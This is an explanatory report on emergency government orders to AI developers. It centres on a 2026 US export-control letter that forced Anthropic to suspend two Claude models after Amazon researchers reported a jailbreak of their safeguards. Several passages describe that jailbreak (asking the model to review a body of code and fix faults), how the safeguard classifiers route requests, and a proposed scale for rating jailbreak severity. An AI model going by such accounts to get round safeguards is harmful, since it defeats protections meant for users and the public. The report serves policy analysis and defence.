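# Emergency Government Orders to AI Developers: Who May Give Them, How to Verify Them and How to Limit Them

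## What an emergency directive to an AI developer is

An emergency directive is a government demand that an AI developer act within hours or days, before any ordinary hearing. The developer is the company that makes the model, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI. The issuing authority is the official or body that gives the order, such as a national ministry, a state attorney general or a police force. The company acts on the order before contesting it, whereas in an ordinary regulatory case the agency gives notice, the company answers, and a decision follows weeks or months later.

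### Three kinds of demand

A suspension order stops some or all users from using a model. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone (Perez, *The Law of Stop*, 2026).

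Two terms from that episode recur throughout the subject. A jailbreak is a prompt, or series of prompts, written to get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) names a suspected jailbreak as the likely reason for the order. It distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which elicit some forbidden material in particular circumstances, from universal ones, which elicit a wide range of it. An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled technology abroad or to a foreign person. Once the government requires a licence for a product, the company must stop supplying it to those recipients until it holds one, which is how the June letter worked as a suspension order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is informed" letter, in which Commerce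 tells one company that it now needs a licence for a stated export, without prior public rulemaking.

An output restriction leaves the model in service but bars it from producing a stated kind of content. On January 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, demanded that xAI stop the use of its model Grok to create and distribute sexual images of children and of people who had not consented. He gave xAI five days to confirm what steps it was taking (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). Earlier that month, India's information technology ministry had ordered the social media platform X to remove obscene material, particularly material generated by Grok, and to report back within 72 hours (The Wire, 2026). Platforms routinely remove posts, but to stop a model from making new images, the developer has to change the model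 or put a filter around it.

A data demand is an order or request for user records, model weights or test results. If police believe that a ChatGPT user is about to kill someone, for example, they may make an emergency data request, which asks OpenAI for that person's conversations without a court order. OpenAI's policy on government requests (OpenAI, 2026) allows disclosure in such a case only if the company believes that the data is necessary to prevent death or serious injury. The agency must also explain why it has no time to obtain a warrant or other legal process. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests for the first half of 2026, along with 146 requests for content and 620 for other records.

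A developer that receives an urgent government letter needs to know early on what legal force it has, because some such letters have none. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Washington asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. OpenAI delayed the release under protest, although by Perez's account the government's leverage rested on voluntary agreements. An emergency data request is also voluntary, since OpenAI may disclose the data but does not have to. A cease-and-desist letter like Bonta's falls between a voluntary request and a binding order. The attorney general asserts that the company is already breaking the law, but would still have to go to court to make it stop.

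### How a developer cuts off a model

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that it uses to turn an input into an output. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own machines or on those of a cloud partner, a company that rents out computing power over the internet, and users never receive them. When someone types into a phone app, the app sends the text to those machines, which run the model and send back the answer. Businesses more often connect through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules for how one program sends requests to another. A bank's own software, for example, can use an API to send questions to the model without anyone opening an app.

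Either way, each request goes to a server that the developer or its partner controls, which checks whether the account may use the model and then runs or refuses the request. The developer can suspend the model within hours by changing that check, because it does not need users' cooperation or have to delete anything. The June letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* reports that Claude's landing page showed the model as unavailable within hours.

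People can reach a model through several products and cloud platforms. A suspension has to close all of them, so cloud partners must be ready to act too. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) lists four Anthropic products through which Fable 5 came back, including the Claude.ai app and the coding tool Claude Code. Customers of the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds regained it separately. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on models in service, describes Google's cloud as having special consent and revocation terms for designated models, including Mythos and Fable. It also describes how a platform can slow a customer's requests, suspend a single customer or workspace, or retire one version of a model. An issuing authority could therefore ask for something narrower than total withdrawal if it sorts users by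 something the platform records. In June the U.S. government sorted them by nationality, which Anthropic could not reliably check.

Output restrictions work at the same point of control. Perez explains that Fable 5 was the same model as Mythos 5 but ran behind classifiers, programs that sorted incoming requests and sent those touching on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic later trained another classifier to block the jailbreak at issue, and access returned. Adding a filter takes longer than switching a model off because somebody has to build and test it, and the filter is still vulnerable to new jailbreaks. Anthropic doubts that any developer can yet make a model fully resistant to them.

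None of these mechanisms works on a model whose weights the public has downloaded. Users run such an open-weight model on their own computers, so their requests never pass through the developer. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, pointed out in 2024 that developers who publish weights cannot rescind access to them. It gave the example of the French company Mistral AI, which released its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a network in which users pass copies directly to one another. Download sites can still remove their copies, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats as a significant barrier for casual users but a weak one for determined people, who can find a copy elsewhere.

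A suspension order to the developer of an open-weight model could thus halt little more than official distribution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks. If that gap holds, even an order suspending a hosted model keeps its general level of capability out of circulation for months at most, and the order's value depends on what defenders and developers do in that time.

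### Two errors

A developer who receives an urgent letter can go wrong by obeying a false or unlawful order, or by delaying compliance with a genuine one. Perez finds a similar pair of risks in the red stop button beside an escalator. For more than twenty minutes in February 2026, riders at a station near Boston passed a man caught in the steps, and none of them pressed the button. He died ten days later. But anyone present can press the button, with or without cause, and a sudden stop can injure riders.

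Every rule about emergency directives trades one of these errors against the other. If the law requires more signatures and a judge's approval, fewer bad orders get through and good ones arrive later. If it tells developers to obey at once, an impostor needs little more than a convincing letterhead. The choice can be put roughly in symbols. Let *p* be the chance that the order is bad, *W* the harm from obeying a bad order, and *D* the harm that occurs while the developer checks a good one. Assuming that the check would expose a bad order, checking first is the better course when

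*p* × *W* > (1 − *p*) × *D*.

If one letter in fifty is bad, the developer should check first whenever the harm of wrongful obedience (*W*) would be more than 49 times the harm of the wait (*D*). Nobody can know these figures exactly, but a fast check is valuable because a ten-minute call makes *D* small in most cases. The answer also depends on *W*, which differs greatly between the kinds of demand.

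A developer can reverse a suspension. Restoring access doesn't undo the harm from the interruption, but it stops that harm from growing. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1, nineteen days after the order. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a commercial model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The users of Mythos 5 included people defending computer networks, who had to work without it while it was suspended.

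The harm from disclosed data has no such end point. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) summarises a discussion among companies, academics and civil society groups about what AI developers hold: prompts, whole conversation histories, and inferences about the user drawn from them. AI tools connected to a person's email or browser may also have access to private messages, screenshots and login credentials. A user can change a leaked password but has no equivalent remedy once the wrong person has read a conversation about an illness or a crime. Model weights are similar, because an impostor who obtained them through a false demand would have a copy that the developer could not recall.

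How much a mistaken disclosure can expose depends partly on decisions the company made before it received the demand. Abdalla notes that a government can obtain only data that the company has kept and can link to a user. Safety can be a reason to keep more data. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could investigate jailbreaks, which also increased the number of records a data demand might reach.

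Wrongly obeying an order to restrict a model's outputs falls between these cases. The developer can remove the filter, but users may never learn that it is there, so the mistake can last much longer than one that made a model suddenly disappear.

All of this concerns *W*. Delay can also do permanent harm, so a rule of acting quickly on suspensions and slowly on data requests would be too simple. If an emergency data request is real, someone may die while the developer checks it. While xAI considered its reply to California, users could keep making images that nobody can fully remove from the internet. If the only danger is that records will disappear, a developer can preserve them without handing them over. On a valid request, OpenAI's US company will preserve user data for 90 days, and for another 90 if the agency asks again, which gives investigators time to seek a warrant.

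### From legal power to record

An emergency directive passes through six steps, and it can fail at any of them.

1. **Power.** Some law must entitle the issuing authority to make this demand of this company. For halting an AI model, Perez finds that US law has not settled who holds that authority.
2. **Drafting.** The authority writes down what the developer must do, to which model, for which users, by when and for how long. It should also give reasons; Anthropic complained that the June letter contained no specific details of the security concern.
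3. **Authentication.** The developer checks that the order comes from the body it names and that nobody has altered it.
4. **Execution.** Engineers and cloud partners change access, install a filter, or collect and send the data.
5. **Review.** A judge or other independent body examines the order. Under after-the-fact validation an order takes effect at once but lapses unless that body approves it within a fixed time.
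6. **Record.** The authority and the developer each keep the order, the times, and an account of what they did, so that others can judge it later.

Authentication may be as simple as calling the department on a number the developer already has. A stronger method uses a hash and a digital signature. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, which the technology publisher TechTarget describes as a fixed-length string of letters and numbers. It changes if the file changes at all. A digital signature is a code computed from a message with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

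Suppose a ministry signs its orders this way. Its software computes the hash of the letter, applies the ministry's secret key to produce the signature, and sends both letter and signature to the developer. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, the US federal standard, the recipient verifies the signature with the claimed signer's public key and the same hash function. If someone changed one digit of the deadline in transit, the check fails. According to NIST's glossary entry *Digital signature*, a signature does not keep the message confidential. The method works only if the developer has the ministry's real public key and nobody has stolen the secret one.

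Even a perfect signature would not settle the first step, whether the sender had the power to give the order. The June order was genuine, since Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported a US official's confirmation that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, but this does not establish that it was lawful. Six days later, a congressional letter to the Commerce Secretary, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), described the action as an apparently significant new use of export-control powers and raised questions about it. Anthropic obeyed the order while objecting to it.

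Police in many countries may lawfully ask for user data in an emergency, and criminals have obtained such data by sending spoofed orders, which are made to look as if they came from a government body. Legal limits on police powers don't stop impostors, and a court that examines the request a week later cannot retrieve the data. Authentication is a separate safeguard, and it doesn't catch a real official who exceeds their powers. A developer that has confirmed who sent an order therefore still has to ask whether the sender was entitled to give it.

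## The June 2026 order that took two Claude models offline

*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes the June 12 order as the first time the US government used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Officials and executives dealt with each other mostly by phone that day, and press accounts of the calls came largely from unnamed people on one side or the other. The written evidence is firmer, because reporters at several outlets saw the letter and Anthropic published statements when the order arrived and when it ended.

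### Launch and Amazon's warning

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, June 9. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use the model to find and repair weaknesses in software.

The government knew about Fable 5 before the public did. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to Anthropic said the company had told officials about the release several times and they had not objected. In *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, a person close to the company said the government had approved it. Any such approval was informal. *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a New York Times article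 reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, explains that an executive order earlier in June had asked developers to volunteer new models for review but gave the government no official role in approving them.

Officials had also considered export controls before anyone at Amazon tested Fable 5. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), drawing partly on the Washington Post, reports that Anthropic had cleared 111 organisations for access to an earlier Mythos model and then added about 50 more. One of them was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. The White House says it threatened Anthropic with export controls at that point. A source close to Anthropic disputes this in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), saying the company withdrew the access without any such threat.

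Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells access to its models. In the days after the launch, Amazon's researchers found prompts that got Fable 5 to provide information its safeguards should have blocked, and Amazon notified Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials on another subject. They urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Two sources familiar with Amazon said Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, including those from other companies. Axios reports that at least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning.

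### The calls and the letter of June 12

Officials say they spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but Anthropic's side says the confrontation began in the early afternoon. A source on that side told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The Philadelphia Inquirer, citing people briefed on the discussions, put the call at 1:15 p.m., with the same deadline. Those people said Anthropic asked what the concern was, since the Commerce Department's own review and testing of Fable had found nothing significant.

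The deadline would have passed at about 2:30 or 2:45. At some point that day, on President Trump's instructions, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei to say that a letter imposing export controls was on its way. A US official described the conversation in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access to Fable at about 10 p.m.

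The evidence suggests that somebody gave Anthropic the 90-minute deadline by phone, though later accounts often merge the phone demand with the letter. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's commentary, mentions the letter and then says that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with its direction. But Anthropic says that the written order took effect immediately, and 90 minutes from 5:21 would have ended at 6:51, some three hours before the models went offline. Herrera and Nolan also put the deadline before the controls. The evidence for a phone deadline comes from Anthropic's source and from people briefed on the talks, while the officials whom reporters quoted described hours of discussion.

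Officials demanded by phone that Anthropic remove the models, but neither account of the call mentions a law requiring it to do so. The letter, by contrast, imposed a licence requirement and threatened prosecution. Anthropic let the first deadline pass while it asked questions, then complied with the letter the same evening.

### The wording of the letter

In his letter to Amodei, Lutnick named the two models and told Anthropic that, "until further notice", it must obtain a licence before supplying either one "to any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, which reprints Bloomberg's report, quotes the passage. Lutnick also explained how to apply for a licence and wrote that failure to comply would bring "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

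He relied on two legal provisions, which Mayer Brown describes. One lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when a product poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lawyers dispute whether either provision covers people who use a model over the internet.

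In his letter, Lutnick asserted an unacceptable risk, the conclusion that the regulation calls for, but gave no facts to support it. Reuters reported that he pointed to the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, whereas Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both descriptions fit the letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Amazon had already notified Anthropic of the jailbreak, but Anthropic had to infer from what officials told it that the jailbreak was the reason for the order.

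The definition of a foreign person also caused confusion. According to the Harvard essay, the export regulations define the term to cover people who are neither citizens nor lawful residents of the United States, as well as entities not incorporated there. On that reading, green-card holders, who are lawful permanent residents, could have kept using Fable 5 inside the country. But The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the restrictions applied to green-card holders, and Anthropic's statement used the looser phrase "any foreign national".

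### Why everyone lost access

The licence requirement covered both supply abroad and access by foreign persons inside the United States. The first would have been easier for Anthropic to control, because a developer can block connections that appear to come from abroad. Such blocking is imperfect, but Anthropic already barred use from China. The second would have been harder. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's own country, known as a deemed export. Access for a Brazilian engineer in Chicago would therefore require a licence, even if an American colleague in the same office could use the model without one.

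An internet address or a payment card does not reveal citizenship or immigration status. When a business buys access for its staff, Anthropic may not know who the individual users are, let alone their nationality. A company could in principle ask every user for a passport or a residence permit, but not between 5:21 and 10 p.m. for a product so widely used. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company suspended the models because the order took effect at once and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Facing criminal penalties for mistakes, Anthropic suspended both models for everyone but kept its other models in service.

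Lutnick apparently wanted the models taken offline. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, Amodei called him back that night after realising that the letter would have this effect, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If so, the nationality rule was the legal means to the general shutdown that officials had demanded by phone at lunchtime, though the letter alone would have seemed narrower.

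The shutdown affected people who had not been accused of anything. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5. Politicians in France and Britain saw the episode as proof that their countries depended on technology Washington could switch off, and Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity. Network defenders also lost a tool. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through Glasswing earlier in June, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.

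### What the two sides said about the jailbreak

Nobody disputes that Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard, but people disagree about how much that mattered and how Anthropic responded when officials raised it.

The administration blamed Anthropic for the order. Senior White House officials told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of asking the company to work with them, and that Bessent had told Amodei directly that he was making a bad decision. David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI czar, wrote in a post quoted by Business Recorder that officials acted "reluctantly" after Amodei "refused" to "fix the jail break or de-deploy the model". A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. To explain why Fable was treated differently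 from its rivals, one official said that other models did not reach the level of Mythos, the model behind Fable's safeguards.

Anthropic called the flaw narrow on the night of the order. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any faults, and that the few it found were minor and already known. The company had examined a report that it believed had led to the order, but said the government itself had given it only verbal evidence. It also said government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

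Anthropic later tested its claim that the results were ordinary by running the tasks from Amazon's report on other models. It reports that three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic's first statement had left out that, in one case, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic disclosed this in the same post as the test results, and reported that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

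These are the company's own tests, but others reached similar conclusions. Katie Moussouris, head of the firm Luta Security, had read the research and said it described ordinary defensive work. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Several US officials told the New York Times that Amazon's document was misleading, because OpenAI's best model also had the capabilities highlighted in the document. However, a US official told Axios, without giving results, that the government had run its own tests.

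Anthropic has the stronger argument about the harm that Amazon demonstrated, because if a weaker model can produce the same output, the output was not dangerous in itself. But officials could still fear that someone would extend the method to the stronger abilities behind the safeguard. Anthropic says the technique unlocked only one borderline behaviour, which the company had blocked as a margin of safety. The administration has published no evidence to the contrary. Semafor reported a suspicion within the government that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but could not establish the basis for it. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos in their talks.

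Whether Amodei "refused" depends on what officials had asked for. A person briefed on the conversations said Anthropic was happy to discuss the concerns, and another source denied that it had refused to resolve them. Neither statement means the company agreed to withdraw Fable, and Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to do so voluntarily. Both sides may be describing the same calls accurately if Anthropic was willing to discuss the flaw but not to take down the model over it. They disagree more directly about how much warning the company received. The official described hours of talks early on Friday, while Anthropic's source told Nolan that the company had heard nothing of a national security threat before the 90-minute demand.

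### How access came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. They met Commerce Department officials on Monday, June 15, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, joined them, according to another Reuters report in Dawn. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, as Herrera and Nolan understood it. Trump's public tone softened before the restrictions were eased. On June 19 he said that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly", in an interview that Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn't See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026) reports.

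Much of the work concerned the classifier that Anthropic trained to block the jailbreak. Anthropic told officials that it had already solved the problem and was only fine-tuning. According to the US official's account in Axios, the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, found the changes insufficient and got Anthropic to make more. Anthropic says the final version blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

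Lutnick eased the order in two stages. On June 26 he wrote to Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown that the company no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list has more than 100 institutions, including major companies and government agencies. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. For a few days, therefore, Anthropic's foreign employees could use Mythos 5 but still needed a licence for Fable 5, which has more safeguards.

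Lutnick's letter of June 30 ended the licence requirement for both models. According to Spencer Fane, he recorded in it Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. He reserved the power to bring the requirement back "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments, but did not define what would count as a breach or promise a hearing first.

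Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Mythos 5 came back for the approved US organisations, while Anthropic went on negotiating access for its other partners at home and abroad. In its own announcement the company described what it would now do for the government:

- give designated agencies earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release;
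- investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify the government and share the new safeguards for testing;
- assign staff and computing power to joint security research;
- help to write a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic also proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The scale has four measures: how far the technique takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. It might rate as more serious on effort, because the prompts were simple. If the two sides had shared such a scale in June, they could at least have argued about the same measures.

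The commitments cover much more than the flaw that started the dispute. Some extend existing practice, since Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years, but the company made the commitments public on the day it regained the right to sell its best model.

### The order at each step

Lutnick used export law, which restricts foreign recipients. An official who wanted to use it to take a model off the market for everyone had to restrict foreigners' access and rely on the company being unable to block only them.

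He drafted the order without conditions for ending it. People familiar with the talks told Wingrove and Metz that US officials had told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it addressed their security concerns. Anthropic therefore had to learn in meetings which fixes would satisfy the officials, and the requirements changed when the government's testers asked for more.

No public account describes how Anthropic checked that the demand and the letter were genuine. The closest thing to a check was the two calls between Lutnick and Amodei. Lutnick announced the letter before it came, and Amodei spoke to him again after reading it. The second call would have exposed a forged letter if the man on the phone was really Lutnick, but the reports do not say whether Amodei recognised the voice or rang a number he already had. Outsiders had less evidence that the letter was genuine. That evening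 Ananya Palyekar of Reuters wrote that the news agency could not immediately verify the first press report of the letter. A US official's confirmation appeared in a Bloomberg Government report dated the next day, after the models were already offline.

The shutdown was quick, and it was complete because the order took effect immediately and left Anthropic no time to set up a narrower shutdown. Business customers had no say. Spencer Fane advises companies to cover sudden government suspensions in their contracts, including who must give notice and who pays.

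The administration itself did the review, and the heads of the agencies involved approved Anthropic's changes one by one before the release. A customer sued and Congress asked questions while the models were still offline, but neither the lawsuit nor the questions had ended the suspension when Lutnick lifted it.

Most of what the public knows about the order comes from leaks. War on the Rocks notes that the June 12 letter was not officially public, although Bloomberg had reported its contents. The phone calls left even less of a record. A note made at the time of the 1 p.m. call, recording who called, what they asked for and under what law, would show whether Anthropic ignored a warning or received an ultimatum with no warning.

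## Which existing powers reach an AI model

Congress has not passed a law on suspending AI models, so a US official who wants to suspend one must rely on a statute written for another purpose. In June 2026 Lutnick used export control. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department regulate exports, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS can amend those regulations publicly or send an "is informed" letter, which binds a single company immediately.

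Commerce had fairly regularly sent such letters to American exporters of semiconductors and chip-making equipment, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letters required licences for dealings with particular parties in China that might be involved in work on weapons of mass destruction. They were private, and Commerce often followed them with public restrictions. Letters of that sort affect sales to a few buyers, but Lutnick used the same kind of letter to cover every foreign person in the world, a breadth that Just Security calls unprecedented.

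### The two provisions Lutnick cited

Lutnick cited a regulation on military intelligence and a statute on emerging technology. The regulation, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* (15 CFR 744.22(b)), lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a licence for "specific exports" of any item under its rules if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in one of the listed countries. These include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A military-intelligence user is an intelligence or reconnaissance arm of the armed services, such as Russia's GRU.

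Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis. It is harder to justify a worldwide licence requirement from that finding. If officials could justify it by arguing that any foreign account might be a front for the GRU, BIS could restrict any product everywhere on the same reasoning, and the list of countries would have no purpose. The phrase "specific exports" also suggests fewer than all exports. Lutnick's letter explained how to apply for a licence, but BIS reviews applications under this regulation with a presumption of denial, so Anthropic's realistic option was to persuade Lutnick to change the order.

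The statute is section 4817 of title 50 of the US Code, which FindLaw reproduces as it stood in January 2024. First, the president leads a process in which several agencies identify emerging technologies essential to national security, with a period for public comment. The Commerce Secretary then sets controls on those technologies. The controls may include temporary measures, and the statute lists "informing a person that a license is required" as one way to impose them. Congress therefore explicitly approved "is informed" letters for this purpose, but only for technologies already identified through the interagency process.

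Four members of the House asked Lutnick whether that had happened, in the letter that the Office of Rep. Liccardo published. (They cited the wrong paragraph; the comment requirement is in subsection (a).) The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, gave a partial answer at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that the order had no interagency review and needed none, because BIS does not have to follow the same process for these letters as for licences. That is a fair reading of section 744.22(b), which has no interagency step, but it does not answer the objection under section 4817, which requires the agencies to identify the technology before Commerce can control it.

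Neither provision sets a threshold for how capable a model has to be. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, says officials might test whether a model adds to what an adversary can already get elsewhere, or only whether it has a dangerous ability. Anthropic's tests on weaker models are a good defence under the first test but irrelevant under the second. Hoefer sees a serious argument for the second, broader test, since nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, but notes that it would cover nearly every leading model. Officials may drift towards the broader test simply because it is much easier to apply.

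### Whether using a model is an export

Both provisions apply only to exports, re-exports and transfers of an item. According to HealSecurity's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, Lutnick's letter covered sending the model out of the United States or from one foreign country to another, transferring it within a foreign country, and releasing it to a foreign person in the United States. When a user in Lyon asks Claude a question, the user receives an answer but the model stays on a server, so the government has to explain why that exchange moves or releases the model.

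The government's case is easiest to make for the weights, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes as the technology itself. But customers never receive the weights, so a control on the weights would instead affect Anthropic staff who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, possibly including researchers the company needed to repair the safeguard.

Dangerous outputs are a second candidate. Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein argues that this could include a model's answers if, for example, they helped someone carry out a cyberattack. Answers do reach the user, so the release requirement is met. But this argument only supports controlling particular answers. To justify a ban on all foreign access, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those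 answers, which returns to the dispute over Amazon's jailbreak. Lutnick's order instead restricted the two models by name and, as Mayer Brown points out, did not identify any controlled items for which the models were necessary.

The government could also argue that a foreign user who collects enough of a model's answers has obtained the technology, even without access to the weights. In a process called distillation, someone sends a model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers, which gives the second model some of the first one's abilities. Anthropic itself has warned that foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, extract its models' capabilities this way.

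However, BIS told companies in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, says this holds only if the foreign user cannot download the software and does not receive any code, licence key or controlled technology. An ordinary Fable 5 user meets the conditions about downloads and code. Whether the user meets the condition about controlled technology depends on the argument about outputs, because an answer that was itself controlled technology would fall outside the opinions.

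BIS has also defined "release" narrowly, explaining in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. Harvard Law Review adds a comparison with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which a computer runs. Giving source code to a foreign person in the United States is a deemed export, but giving them object code is not, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should hardly make a chat a release. However, sending object code abroad is still an export, so the comparison is weaker for a user in Lyon than for a Brazilian engineer in Chicago.

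The order's legal basis was thus weakest where it applied to foreign persons inside the country, yet that part led Anthropic to suspend the models for everyone.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, gives critics weak further support at most. The bill would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology, and Mayer Brown reads it as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. But members may vote for such a bill just to settle doubt about whether BIS already has the power, and a bill that has passed only one chamber is poor evidence of what Congress meant in 2018.

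BIS has since issued a public rule on one kind of remote access, though to chips rather than AI models. Under the interim rule of November 16, 2026 that Wiley describes, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide very large amounts of computing power to companies based in certain countries. Because the requirement applies to supplying the chips, BIS did not need to treat renting them as an export, and it narrowed its old cloud opinions without abandoning them. BIS also formally cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that would have put model weights on the control list.

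Anthropic would have a further defence, because the regulations exempt software that its maker has disseminated widely. Harvard Law Review considers this plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with the company's better argument, that users receive no software when they chat with Claude, so a lawyer could plead the two only as alternatives.

Commerce could avoid some of these problems by using other parts of export law. It could publish a control in a temporary category of its list, as Mayer Brown suggests, and so tell every developer which technical features make a model subject to the control. Or it could regulate what Americans do instead of what they export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) cites a power that Congress added in 2022 over US persons' activities "relating to specific foreign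 military, security, or intelligence services". Running a model for the GRU could count as such an activity even if nothing left the country. But because this power is limited to specific services, it would not support an order against foreigners in general.

### Emergency economic and communications powers

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a president who declares a national emergency over a foreign threat may regulate dealings in property in which a foreign person has an interest. The Treasury uses this power to impose sanctions, and its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services. Under IEEPA, the government would not have to treat a conversation with a model as an export. Harvard Law Review nonetheless considers IEEPA a weaker legal basis than export law. The existing emergency order on information technology was written to address imports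 from foreign adversaries, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

IEEPA also has an exception for "informational materials", known as the Berman Amendment, which protects the exchange of materials such as publications and films across borders. A chatbot's answers are largely text that people read, and a customer suing over the June order has argued that they qualify. The argument is strong for an essay or a translation, but weaker for a working attack program, because the recipient runs that text as a tool.

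The exception also matters for the June order. Section 4817, as FindLaw gives it, forbids the Commerce Secretary to control under that provision any technology "described in section 1702(b)", which includes the Berman Amendment. Harvard Law Review is therefore only partly right to describe the exception as a limit that the export regulations lack. If a court held that Fable 5 or its answers were informational materials, Lutnick would lose one of his two legal grounds but keep the other, the military-intelligence regulation.

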